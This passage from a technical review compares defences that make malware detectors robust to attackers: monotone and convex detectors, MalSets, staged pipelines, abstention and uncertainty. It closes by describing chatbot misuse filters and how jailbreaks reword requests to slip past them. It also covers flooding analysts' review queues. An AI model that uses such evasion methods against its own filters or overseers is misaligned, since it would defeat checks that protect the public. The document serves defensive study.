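| 50% | 6.8% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 bytes | 1 byte |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 bytes | 0 bytes |

Lowering the vote threshold from 50% to 5% roughly quadrupled the median guarantee for malicious files without increasing false positives or missed malware. Benign files lost most of their protection, but attackers seldom want a benign file flagged. A strict false-positive rate therefore need not shrink the guarantee if the operator achieves it through the base detector instead of the vote.

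Ponte and colleagues' concern has some practical basis. Some of their models divide a file into only 12 parts and so allow only a few vote thresholds, which means an operator might not get close to a chosen FPR by changing the vote alone. Recalibration also takes computing time. Judging by their speed scores, the random-deletion version of BBDnn takes about three seconds per file. Scoring the roughly 35,000 benign validation files would therefore take a little over a day on a similar processor, which seems manageable for a benchmark of this size.

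Huang and colleagues' result also has limits. They set the FPR on the test files instead of on separate data, and they did not test an FPR of 0.1%. At 0.5%, ordinary MalConv missed only 1.8% of the malware, so smoothing roughly quadrupled the misses. The benign files in that test came from a single Windows 7 machine with about 300 software packages. On files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% of bytes deleted and to 86.9% with 99% deleted. The median radii were 22 and 68 bytes, respectively.

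Guarantees of this size can cover some attacks that edit a file's header. They may also be relevant to hand-written detection rules, since Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches in one widely used rule format depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But many published attacks change tens of kilobytes, and some change several megabytes. Of six attacks tested with no limit on the number of edits, four succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against ordinary MalConv, although most of the altered files were far outside the certified radius.

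## Detectors with guarantees for malicious inputs only

Attackers seldom want benign inputs flagged, so several designs guarantee only that a flagged malicious input stays flagged. One of them, the monotone detector, guarantees this no matter how much content an attacker adds.

### Monotone detectors

A monotone detector's malicious score can never fall when an attacker adds or increases features. Let f be the score, t the threshold and x the features of a malicious file that the detector flags. Added content changes the features to x′, and no feature is lower than before. Then

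f(x′) ≥ f(x), because the detector is monotone

f(x) ≥ t, because the detector flags the original file

The altered file therefore scores at least t, and the detector flags it too.

The argument holds at every threshold, even against attackers who know the whole model and can add any amount of content. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the certified radius shrinks as the threshold rises. At any FPR, the detection rate against an attacker who can only add content equals the ordinary detection rate. The drawback of the guarantee is therefore a lower ordinary detection rate.

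A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. A neural network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease as their input rises. The training program can keep boosted trees monotone by rejecting any split that would give higher feature values a lower score, and by limiting the scores below each split so that later splits preserve this order.

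Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, repeated Grosse and colleagues' experiments using networks with non-negative weights. The networks resisted the attack completely but were less accurate, so Kouzemtchenko also tried softer restrictions. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also proposes non-negative weights for malware and spam detectors, with a small loss of accuracy.

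The features also have to be suitable, because non-negative weights keep the score from falling only if the values they multiply don't fall. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three studies that evaded a non-negative version of MalConv by appending content, possibly because the appended bytes lowered some of those values.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new line can raise the score but never lower it, so malware can't evade detection by adding harmless activity. But a benign program's score can't fall either, which could cause false alarms on programs that run for a long time.

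### The cost in detection

A monotone detector can't use added benign evidence to lower a score. For example, ransomware and backup tools both read thousands of files. An ordinary detector might learn that such a program is usually harmless if it also has a settings window and help pages. A monotone detector has to score that program at least as high as an otherwise identical one without them. To avoid flagging the backup tools, the operator has to raise the threshold, which lets some ransomware through.

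A detector can still use benign evidence that attackers can't add, by treating its absence as suspicious. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) does this with digital signatures. Each signature feature is 0 if a particular trusted company signed the program and 1 if it did not. Attackers can easily remove a signature but can't easily obtain one, so they can only raise the feature.

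Incer and colleagues checked which way an attacker could easily change each feature. They kept eight of 13 feature categories, including imported functions and file operations, and dropped features such as IP addresses that attackers could change freely. They also merged features that attackers could swap for one another. For example, malware authors can replace one packer (a tool that hides a program's code) with another, so a single feature records whether a program uses any packer.

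The data covered 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, the researchers trained boosted trees on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware at a 0.9% FPR, and the monotone one caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The difference ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the dates.

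Incer and colleagues call this loss the cost of security, but some of it may come from the monotone detector's smaller feature set rather than from the constraint. That detector used about 100,000 features, while the ordinary one used about 200,000.

The monotone detector caught much less malware at stricter thresholds. On the November 2013 data, it caught 59% of the malware at a 0.75% FPR, 46% at 0.33% and 37% at 0.24%. The ordinary detector caught 59% at 0.34%. The paper reports no results at a 0.1% FPR, which would have allowed only about 16 false alarms in this test set.

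Monotonicity also did not stop false alarms from increasing over time. At a fixed threshold, the March 2013 monotone detector's FPR rose from 1.0% to 9.1% by February 2014. The ordinary detector's FPR rose to 9.6%.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost detections by flagging a file if either detector flagged it. False alarms from both detectors count toward the same limit, so each needs a stricter threshold. In one combination, the monotone detector caught 56% of the malware at a 0.56% FPR, and the ordinary one caught 69% at 0.79%. Together they caught 73% at 1.10%, about as much as the ordinary detector caught alone at 0.91%. Attackers may still be able to hide the 17% that only the ordinary detector caught by adding content to those files, but this can't hide the 56% that the monotone detector caught.

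Microsoft has run monotone detectors alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. The monotone detectors catch less malware overall, but one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other Defender model catches. Microsoft gives no FPR. Another model combines all the detectors' scores, and the guarantee holds for the final verdict only if that model preserves it. Otherwise, a lower score from an ordinary detector could outweigh the monotone detector's score.

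Microsoft's monotone models don't use signatures, because some malware, including the LockerGoga ransomware, carries valid ones. Attackers often obtain these by impersonating legitimate companies. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by trusting signatures only from well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data.

### Rewriting robust detectors as monotone ones

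Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. They argue that every robust detector is a monotone detector on suitable features.

The result holds because the detector's own verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, can serve as the only feature. Because the detector is robust, an attacker can't lower this feature from 1 to 0. A second detector that returns this feature is monotone and gives the same verdicts.

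The published proof orders programs by score instead of by verdict, which requires a stronger assumption than the paper's definition of robustness. If the threshold is 0.5 and an attack lowers a file's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the detector can still be robust by that definition. But if the operator raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the attack succeeds. A detector is robust at every threshold only if the attack never lowers a file's score.

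The theorem gives no method for finding suitable features, since the argument starts with a detector that is already robust. ERDALT, a system by Gimenez and colleagues, learns them from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls by one and the count for the second rises by one, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns weighted sums like this, and a monotone network turns them into a score.

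Let δ be the change that one edit makes to the features, and let L be the first layer. Training pushes L(δ) towards values of zero or more for every edit in the examples. Since L is linear, the effect of several edits is

L(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = L(x) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ L(x)

The monotone network's score therefore can't fall, provided that the examples cover every possible edit and training fully meets the condition. ERDALT was trained on 1,033 altered files, so its robustness in practice is an experimental finding.

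The researchers ran eight automated attacks, with a minute for each, on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. The last column gives the share of files that were still detected under all eight.

| Features | Model | Area under the ROC curve | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
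| EMBER | ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| EMBER features that the example attacks never lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |

The monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one because many EMBER features can fall when an attacker adds content. For example, some features measure each character's share of a file's text, and adding text lowers the share of any character the new text lacks. A random forest with the unsafe features removed did better than ERDALT on both measures. However, the forest has no guarantee, and the attacks did not use the models' weights, so a stronger attacker might evade it.

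The areas under the curve are a poor measure of detection at low FPRs. An area of 93% is consistent with any detection rate from 0% to 93% at a 0.1% FPR. The test set had 4,611 benign files, so a 0.1% FPR would allow at most four false alarms.

### Feature-convex networks

Monotone detectors guarantee nothing if the attacker can lower features. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, propose a detector whose guarantee covers changes in any direction, up to a limited size. Its score g is a convex function of the input, so it never falls below a straight-line approximation drawn at any point. The guarantee follows in three steps:

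1. Let sᵢ be the slope of the score in feature i at the original file x. For any change δ, convexity gives g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + s₁δ₁ + … + sₙδₙ.
2. If the sizes of the changes add up to r, the slope terms can lower the score by at most r × s_max, where s_max is the steepest slope in either direction.
3. The file stays flagged if g(x) − r × s_max is still above the threshold t.

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

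r = (g(x) − t) / s_max

In a linear detector, s_max is the largest weight, which Sec-SVM limits. The straight line gives a lower limit on the score but no upper limit, so benign files get no matching guarantee.

Raising the threshold shrinks the radius linearly. For a file with a score of 3 and a steepest slope of 0.02, the radius is 150 at a threshold of 0, 100 at a threshold of 1 and 50 at a threshold of 2. At a threshold of 3, the detector no longer flags the file even without an attack.

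A network is convex if its units replace negative values with zero and its weights after the first layer are non-negative. The first layer can have negative weights, so the network can still use evidence that a file is benign. However, the region that passes as benign must be convex, so if two files pass, every mixture of their features passes too. If benign programs form separate clusters, the detector has to pass any malware that lies between them or flag some of the benign programs.

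Pfrommer and colleagues relax this restriction by first transforming the input, for example by adding each value's distance from the average as an extra feature. The certified radius is then divided by the most the transformation can magnify a change to the input, which is a factor of two in this example.

Their malware experiment used no such transformation. The detector had to distinguish one malware family, Allaple.A, from a mixture of 24 others, and the certificates covered the mixture. The experiment included no benign programs, which are hard to share because of licensing. Each file was represented as an image with one pixel per byte, so a radius of r covers r overwritten bytes. The radii were about 100 times as large as those from randomized smoothing, and computing one took about 3 milliseconds, compared with nearly two minutes for smoothing.

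Pfrommer and colleagues call the byte guarantee "primarily illustrative", because reordering a few unrelated instructions can change many bytes. They also set thresholds to make the two error rates equal, which is far from how a security operator would set them. They propose a chart of the share of inputs certified at each radius and threshold, which would show an operator how much protection remains at a strict FPR, but their example uses handwritten digits.

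### MalSets and the problem with adding up features

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detection by changing how a detector combines features. Their system, MalSets, classifies Android apps using the strings that Drebin extracts, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses.

Linear detectors and conventional neural networks first add up contributions from all the features. In a network, each string in the app adds a positive or negative number to every unit in the first layer. Suppose a malicious string adds 3 to one unit and each benign string adds −1. After the attacker adds three benign strings, the total is zero and the unit no longer indicates malware. In DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, an attack lowered the share of active malware-indicating units from 28% to 13%.

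MalSets takes the largest contribution instead of the sum. The maximum of 3, −1, −1 and −1 is 3, and adding benign strings can't lower it.

This change alone is not enough. Some units indicate that an app is benign, and added strings can raise those units. If the final layer subtracts their values, the score still falls. A network with the maximum but no other protection lost 99.5% of its detections to an attacker who knew the model. MalSets therefore also requires non-negative weights in the final layer:

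score = w₁r₁ + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀ + b

Here rⱼ is the largest value that any string in the app gives to unit j. Adding strings can't lower any rⱼ, so it can't lower the score.

The part of MalSets that evaluates individual strings can have negative weights, whereas a conventional monotone network needs non-negative weights in every layer. MalSets also uses a general text encoder to turn each string into numbers, so it can evaluate strings that first appear after training. The other detectors in the comparison use a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covered only 27% of a typical app's strings during the test period.

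### The MalSets benchmark

The Hypercube dataset contains 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted an app as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, which was true of about 10%. They trained each detector on apps from 2021. Every month after that, they labelled the 400 new apps that the detector was least certain about and used them to update it. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

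Five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to a malicious one:

- **Blind random** picks pieces at random and knows nothing about the detector.
- **Informed random** picks only pieces that add a feature the detector uses.
- **EvadeDroid** tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the score.
- **AdvDroidZero** uses the detector's scores to guide its search and can also add permissions.
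- **APG** knows the whole model and always adds the piece that lowers the score most.

The researchers applied each piece's known effect to the app's feature list instead of building every altered app. The table covers eight of the 12 existing or adapted detectors, two more monotone versions the researchers built, and MalSets with and without its constraint. All figures are percentages. The last column gives F1 when APG alters all the malware and the altered apps also enter the monthly updates.

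| Detector | F1, no attack | Attack success, blind random | Attack success, APG | F1, updates include altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 66.8 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM (linear) | 26.9 | 68.5 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Monotone Drebin | 23.6 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 78.7 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0 | 0 | 23.9 |
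| DeepDrebin (network) | 37.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 17.4 |
| RAMDA (network) | 36.3 | 12.2 | 64.4 | 25.2 |
| DRMD (network) | 43.6 | 49.2 | 100 | 32.3 |
| Monotone DeepDrebin | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 13.1 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 46.9 | 96.5 | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0 | 0 | 38.4 |

The other four detectors had F1 scores between 24.2% and 39.6%, and APG succeeded against them at least 95.7% of the time. Even the blind attacker, who needs no knowledge of the detector, got about half or more of the previously detected malware past most detectors without a guarantee.

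The zeros for the monotone detectors follow from the proof, so their F1 without an attack is more informative. MalSets matches the ordinary random forest and boosted trees, and is 14.5 points ahead of the best earlier type of monotone detector. The monotonicity constraint lowers its F1 by 20% relative to the unconstrained version, compared with about 23% for Drebin, 37% for boosted trees and 65% for DeepDrebin. MalSets' lead over monotone Drebin therefore comes mainly from the higher F1 of its unconstrained version.

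Taking the maximum was not essential. With non-negative weights in the final layer, a version that summed the contributions was also impossible to evade, because its units could output only non-negative values. Its F1 was 36.3%, two points lower than with the maximum. The text encoder was not essential either. A monotone version with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no encoder reached 40.5%, slightly above MalSets, although its confidence estimates were less reliable.

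The value of the constraint depends on how much of the malware attackers alter. These F1 scores imply that MalSets does better only when APG-style attackers alter more than about a quarter of it, assuming that the false alarms stay the same and altered apps don't enter the updates. The unconstrained version is more competitive when the updates include altered apps. Its F1 under attack was then 36.7%, or 30.3% if attackers kept adding code until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be sent for labelling.

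### False alarms behind the F1 scores

Herzog and colleagues list the FPR and the share of malware missed among their measures, but their results tables give only F1. With malware making up 9.5% of apps, an F1 of 38.4% could mean 25% detection at an FPR of about 0.5%, or 50% detection at an FPR of about 12%. Some operators might accept the first detector, but hardly any would accept an FPR of 12%.

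Detectors with similar F1 scores can also catch very different amounts of malware. An analysis of how APG affects individual units attacked 549 apps that DRMD had detected and 109 that DeepDrebin had detected, apparently from the same set, although the two detectors' F1 scores in the main comparison are only six points apart. MalSets' training gives malicious apps extra weight because they are rare, which tends to increase false alarms at the default threshold. Its detection rate at a 0.1% FPR is unknown.

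### Malware that no monotone detector can separate

Suppose a malicious app has features A and B, and a benign app has A, B and C. A monotone detector has to score the benign app at least as high as the malicious one, so no choice of weights or training method lets it flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one.

Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of the malware has this problem when the detector uses the usual list of 10,000 strings. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all strings. Longer lists help because they are more likely to include a string that the benign app lacks.

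These shares don't directly limit detection at a given FPR. If one large benign app contains the features of many malicious ones, flagging them all may cause only one false alarm. The remaining 97% may still be hard to detect. A malicious app may differ from every benign app only by a web address that appears in no other app, and a detector can't learn from earlier apps that this address is suspicious.

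### Removed features and poisoned training data

The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features, since removing a feature can lower a monotone score. In MalSets, each unit takes its value from a single string, so if an attacker hides that string, the unit falls to the next-highest value. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove and obfuscate features, but they do not test such attacks. They say that how to remove malicious features from a real app without breaking it is an open problem.

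Monotonicity also does not protect the training data. An attacker could publish harmless apps that contain strings typical of malware. If analysts then label those apps as benign, the next monthly update may lower the weight the detector gives the same strings in real malware. Until that update, the apps may cause false alarms, because adding suspicious strings can only raise a benign app's score.

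## Combining detectors and referring uncertain cases to people

Operators rarely rely on a single detector. They can combine several and send doubtful inputs to an analyst instead of deciding automatically. How much combining detectors helps depends on the rule that turns their verdicts into one.

### "Both" and "either" rules

Under a "both" rule, the system flags an input only if two detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, the FPRs multiply, so detectors with FPRs of 5% and 1% have a joint FPR of 0.05%. The detection rates multiply too, and an attacker has to evade only one detector.

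Under an "either" rule, the system flags an input if at least one detector does. The false-positive rates roughly add, so two detectors at 0.1% have a joint rate of almost 0.2%, but an attacker has to evade both.

A fair comparison holds the joint FPR constant. Suppose two independent detectors follow the bell-curve model used earlier, with d = 5, and the operator allows a joint FPR of 0.1%. Each detector can then have an FPR of 3.2% under a "both" rule but only 0.05% under an "either" rule.

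| Attack | One detector alone | Both must flag | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Lowers one detector's score by 2 | 46% | 87% | 97% |
| Lowers both detectors' scores by 2 | – | 76% | 62% |
| Evades one detector completely | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The "both" rule, which flags an input only when both detectors flag it, does better against an attack that weakens both detectors somewhat. Its thresholds are more lenient, so the attack has to lower a malicious input's scores by more to avoid detection. But the rule fails entirely if the attacker can defeat either detector.

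### Shared errors and transferred attacks

Real detectors often make the same mistakes. If an unusual installer accounts for 0.5% of benign files and sets off both detectors, the "both" rule has an FPR of at least 0.5%, ten times the rate calculated by multiplying their individual FPRs. Shared false alarms do less harm under an "either" rule, but shared misses remove its advantage. Two detectors that each miss 10% of malware would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same files.

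Attackers can cause several detectors to miss the same file, because a file altered to evade one model sometimes evades others too. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version of the Petya ransomware altered to evade a single decision-tree model. The number of commercial products on VirusTotal that detected it fell from 59 to 40. An operator who flagged every file that any product flagged would still have caught it, but would also have had every product's false alarms.

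Attacks transfer less well between detectors that use different information. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tested four detectors on 1,100 malicious Android apps altered to evade a substitute for DeepDrebin. The table shows results for the versions of the detectors without any added measure of uncertainty.

| Detector | Main input | Detection, no attack | Detection, strongest attack |
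|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Drebin's yes-or-no features | 96% | 0% |
| MultimodalNN | Counts of permissions, strings, function calls and instructions | 98% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | Sequence of instructions | 92% | 85% |
| Droidetec | Sequence of function calls | 98% | 66% |

Combining DeepDrebin with MultimodalNN would not have helped against this attack. Flagging a sample when either DeepDrebin or DeepDroid flags it would still have caught 85%, but the attack was not designed to evade DeepDroid.

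### Staged pipelines

Some detectors are too slow to run on every input. A common solution is to run a fast, sensitive detector first and pass only suspicious inputs to the slower one, as some filters for language models also do. With a million benign files a day and a first-stage FPR of 5%, the second stage receives 50,000 of them. At eight seconds a file, it needs 111 hours of computing, compared with about 2,200 to scan all the files. If it wrongly flags 1% of the benign files it receives, 500 false alarms remain. This is a "both" rule, meaning that both stages must flag a file, so malware that evades the fast stage never reaches the slow one.

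A pipeline can instead follow an "either" rule, in which each stage blocks what it recognises and passes on the rest. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) is a Windows malware detector that works this way, stopping its analysis at the first alarm. It first checks a file against about 2,700 signatures, which are hand-written patterns found in known malware. MalConv examines the file next, followed by boosted trees. The last stage is a neural network called Nebula, which reads a log of what the program does in an emulator that imitates a Windows computer.

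| Test files | Detector | Detection | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware from before 2018 | Boosted trees alone | 91% | 0.41% |
| Malware from before 2018 | SLIFER | 94% | 4.1% |
| Files from 2022 | Boosted trees alone | 75% | 0.28% |
| Files from 2022 | SLIFER | 89% | 6.4% |

Ponte and colleagues conclude that SLIFER outperforms single models, but its FPR was 10 to 23 times that of the trees. Most of the extra false alarms came from the stages before emulation, and MalConv alone had FPRs of 2.0% and 4.8%. When the researchers reset the thresholds to bring the FPRs closer, the trees caught 95% of the 2022 malware at an FPR of 7.1%, and SLIFER caught 92% at 6.1%. SLIFER therefore had no clear advantage over the trees on ordinary malware.

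Emulation also failed on many files, including 45% of those from 2022. SLIFER passes a file if none of the stages that manage to analyse it raises an alarm. Treating failures as malicious would have raised the FPR to 38% on the older files and 26% on the newer ones, but ignoring them means that malware can escape detection by making the analysis crash.

To test robustness, the researchers added content from benign programs to malware until the trees missed it when used alone. SLIFER still caught 86% or 87% of these files, depending on where the content was added. With content inserted as new sections, detection fell from 86% to 76% without emulation and to 71% without signatures. The signatures helped partly because they sometimes matched patterns in the inserted content. These figures probably overstate the benefit of combining detectors, because the attack targeted only the trees and because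 SLIFER's FPR was much higher than theirs.

SLIFER took about 0.2 seconds to process a malicious file but 6.3 seconds to process a benign one, because benign files usually pass through every stage. A million benign files would take one machine about 73 days. Stopping at the first alarm therefore saves little time when almost all files are benign.

### A compound system that also clears files early

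*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) addresses this cost with OBELISK, a system whose three levels are signatures, boosted trees and Nebula. OBELISK uses only the 236 signatures that raised no false alarms on the training data, and it immediately passes files on a list of 2,648 known Windows files.

In the standard version, every file that the first two levels neither recognise nor flag goes to emulation. The filtered versions give the trees two thresholds. If p is the trees' estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, the system does the following:

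- passes the file if p is at most δ
- flags it if p is at least 1 − δ
- sends it to emulation otherwise.

The researchers tried 12 values of δ from 0.0001 to about 0.037. With a larger δ, the trees decide more cases. They also tried training the later levels only on files that the earlier levels had not settled, for 37 configurations in all. The test set had 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign files, excluding those the emulator could not analyse. The researchers compared the systems at an FPR of about 1%.

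| Version | Training | Time per file | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All data, over 100 hours | At least 4 seconds | Highest against nearly all attackers |
| Filtered, medium δ | All data, over 100 hours | Much shorter | Close to standard |
| Filtered, largest δ | Unsettled files only; fastest | Among the shortest | Much weaker |

The version that was fastest to train still detected about 96% of unaltered malware. But its emulation model had trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 for the standard version, and stopped almost no attacks that got past the first two levels. A large δ also lets an attacker evade the whole system by getting a low enough score from the trees. Very small values of δ sent more files to emulation, which was less accurate than the trees, so detection of ordinary malware fell.

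The attacks started from 700 malicious files. Some simulated attackers knew nothing about the system, while others knew the signatures, the trees or both. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Ponte and colleagues did not attack the emulation level directly or optimise attacks against the whole system, so the true robustness may be lower.

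Even failed attacks slowed the system down, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached emulation. The researchers leave for future work whether an attacker could deliberately overload the emulation level. Their comparison does not show which version is best at stricter thresholds.

### Abstaining as a third outcome

A detector can also abstain, which means that it refers an input to a person or another system instead of flagging or passing it. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, define two kinds of error for such a detector:

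- Nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector misclassifies or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it misclassifies without abstaining.

One paper proves that if the decision boundary stays fixed, enlarging the region in which the detector abstains always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, no matter how the designer chooses the region.

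The reason is easiest to see when only malicious inputs are altered. Let A be a set of inputs that the detector used to pass and now refers. As before, P(A) is the share of benign inputs in A, Q(A) is the share of altered malicious inputs in A, and b is the base rate. Then

increase in nominal error = (1 − b)P(A)

decrease in adversarial error = bQ(A)

Suppose A contains 0.1% of benign inputs and half of the altered malicious ones. With a million inputs a day, 100 of them malicious, the detector refers 50 more attacks and about 1,000 more benign inputs. Most of the added referrals are therefore benign, which is the same base-rate problem that flagging has.

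The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, which count abstaining as an error only on unaltered inputs. Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are possible. Under their definitions, every referred attack counts as a success for the defender, but in practice someone has to review it in time.

### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose two analysts spend five minutes on each case, can review 200 cases a day together, and always reach the right verdict. The detector handles a million events a day, 100 of them malicious. It blocks 60 attacks automatically and refers another 30 to the analysts, along with 170 benign events. The analysts review all 200 referred cases, so the system stops 90 of the 100 attacks.

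The operator then widens the referral range to catch more attacks, and the detector refers 38 attacks and 1,000 benign events. The analysts can review about a fifth of these cases. If they pick at random, they find only seven attacks.

An attacker can cause the same overload deliberately. If someone submits 1,800 harmless files designed to look slightly suspicious, analysts using the original range can review only a tenth of the queue.

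| Situation | Cases referred | Attacks referred | Attacks reviewed | Attacks stopped, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original range | 200 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Wider range | 1,038 | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| Original range, flooded queue | 2,000 | 30 | 3 | 63 |

Reviewing the highest scores first would solve the problem with the wider range, because the analysts would see the same 200 cases as before. It may not help against flooding, because the analysts may review none of the 30 real attacks if the attacker can give the decoys higher scores.

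The table assumes that the system lets unreviewed cases through. If it blocks them instead, flooding no longer helps attacks get in, but about 153 of the 170 legitimate events go unreviewed and stay blocked. That may be acceptable for email attachments that can wait until the next day but unacceptable for a hospital's software. Flooding would be harder if the system limited how many cases one sender can add to the queue, or grouped near-identical files so that one review covers them all.

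### Using uncertainty to improve detection

Analysts' time is best spent on cases that the detector is likely to get wrong. Signs of such cases include a score near the threshold and disagreement between several models trained on the same data. If two models each give a file a 50% probability of being malicious, both scores indicate mixed evidence. If one gives it 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data contained few similar files.

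Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of uncertainty to adjust scores. In the simplest version,

adjusted score = average score + α₁ × disagreement + α₂ × average uncertainty of the individual models

They chose α₁ and α₂ on separate validation data to maximise detection at a given FPR limit. Their largest test used SOREL-20M, a dataset from the security company Sophos, with 1.36 million malicious and 2.83 million benign test files. They combined five neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

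| FPR limit | Detection, average of five networks | Detection, with uncertainty adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 80.5% |

At the strictest limit, the paper reports expected detection rates of 69% for earlier methods and 80% for its own. Nearly all of the gain came from averaging. The uncertainty adjustment added about 0.2 percentage points and raised false alarms from 12 to 15, so some of its benefit may come from a slightly looser threshold. Averaging probably helps most at strict limits because a chance error in one network is then not enough to flag a benign file, which needs high scores from most of them.

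The adjustment was more useful for keeping boosted trees within their FPR limit. With a limit of 0.1%, it cut their actual FPR from 0.149% to 0.109%, and a more elaborate version cut it to 0.097%. Detection rose slightly, from 52.6% to 53.2% with the original adjustment and 53.4% with the more elaborate one.

Uncertainty also helped identify files worth reviewing. The models' uncertainty tended to be higher for files they misclassified. On EMBER2018, two of the three kinds of model also had higher uncertainty for the 363 test files from malware families absent from the training data. But these files were unfamiliar by chance, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test malware altered to evade the models.

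### Uncertainty under attack

The Android study by Li and colleagues tested this later in 2021, though with different models. They built six versions of each of four detectors. Five of the versions used a method meant to make the detector's confidence more reliable, such as averaging ten networks. These methods helped to some extent with apps from new sources or later years. But under the strongest attack, every version of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN missed all the altered malware. They also gave it almost no chance of being malicious, so a system that refers uncertain cases to people would have let it through.

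Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that attackers change malware as little as possible, which leaves it in regions with few training examples, where models disagree. They report that disagreement was highly effective at revealing altered Android, Windows and PDF malware without reducing ordinary detection, especially when training kept the models diverse. Their simulated attackers had full knowledge of the target model.

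The two studies used different attacks and training methods, which may explain their conflicting results. If an attacker stops altering a file just past the decision boundary, some models will probably disagree about it, but if the attacker continues until every model classifies it as benign with high confidence, there is no uncertainty to detect.

Adversarial training can make such changes harder to find. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to networks of this kind on a dataset of more than 20 million samples, and reports that it improved robustness to stronger attacks by up to 15%.

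## Filters that block misuse of language models

Companies that offer chatbots have much the same problem as operators of malware detectors. Chatbot filters check huge numbers of conversations, very few of them harmful, and some users keep rewording harmful requests until one gets through. Researchers call a successful rewording a jailbreak. A false alarm here is a legitimate request that the system refuses.

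Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results for its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It focuses on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field. A person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so an occasional answer is less dangerous than a universal jailbreak.

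### Training data from written rules

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The training data come from these rules:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, along with answers.
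2. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase or disguise the examples without changing their meaning.
4. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes further attacks.
5. The researchers add harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of adversarial training. The permitted categories help limit false alarms because they supply harmless examples on the same subjects as the forbidden ones. The company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data.

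### Checking the prompt and the answer

One classifier scores the prompt. A second scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the full answer will be harmful. The system blocks the exchange if either score exceeds its threshold.

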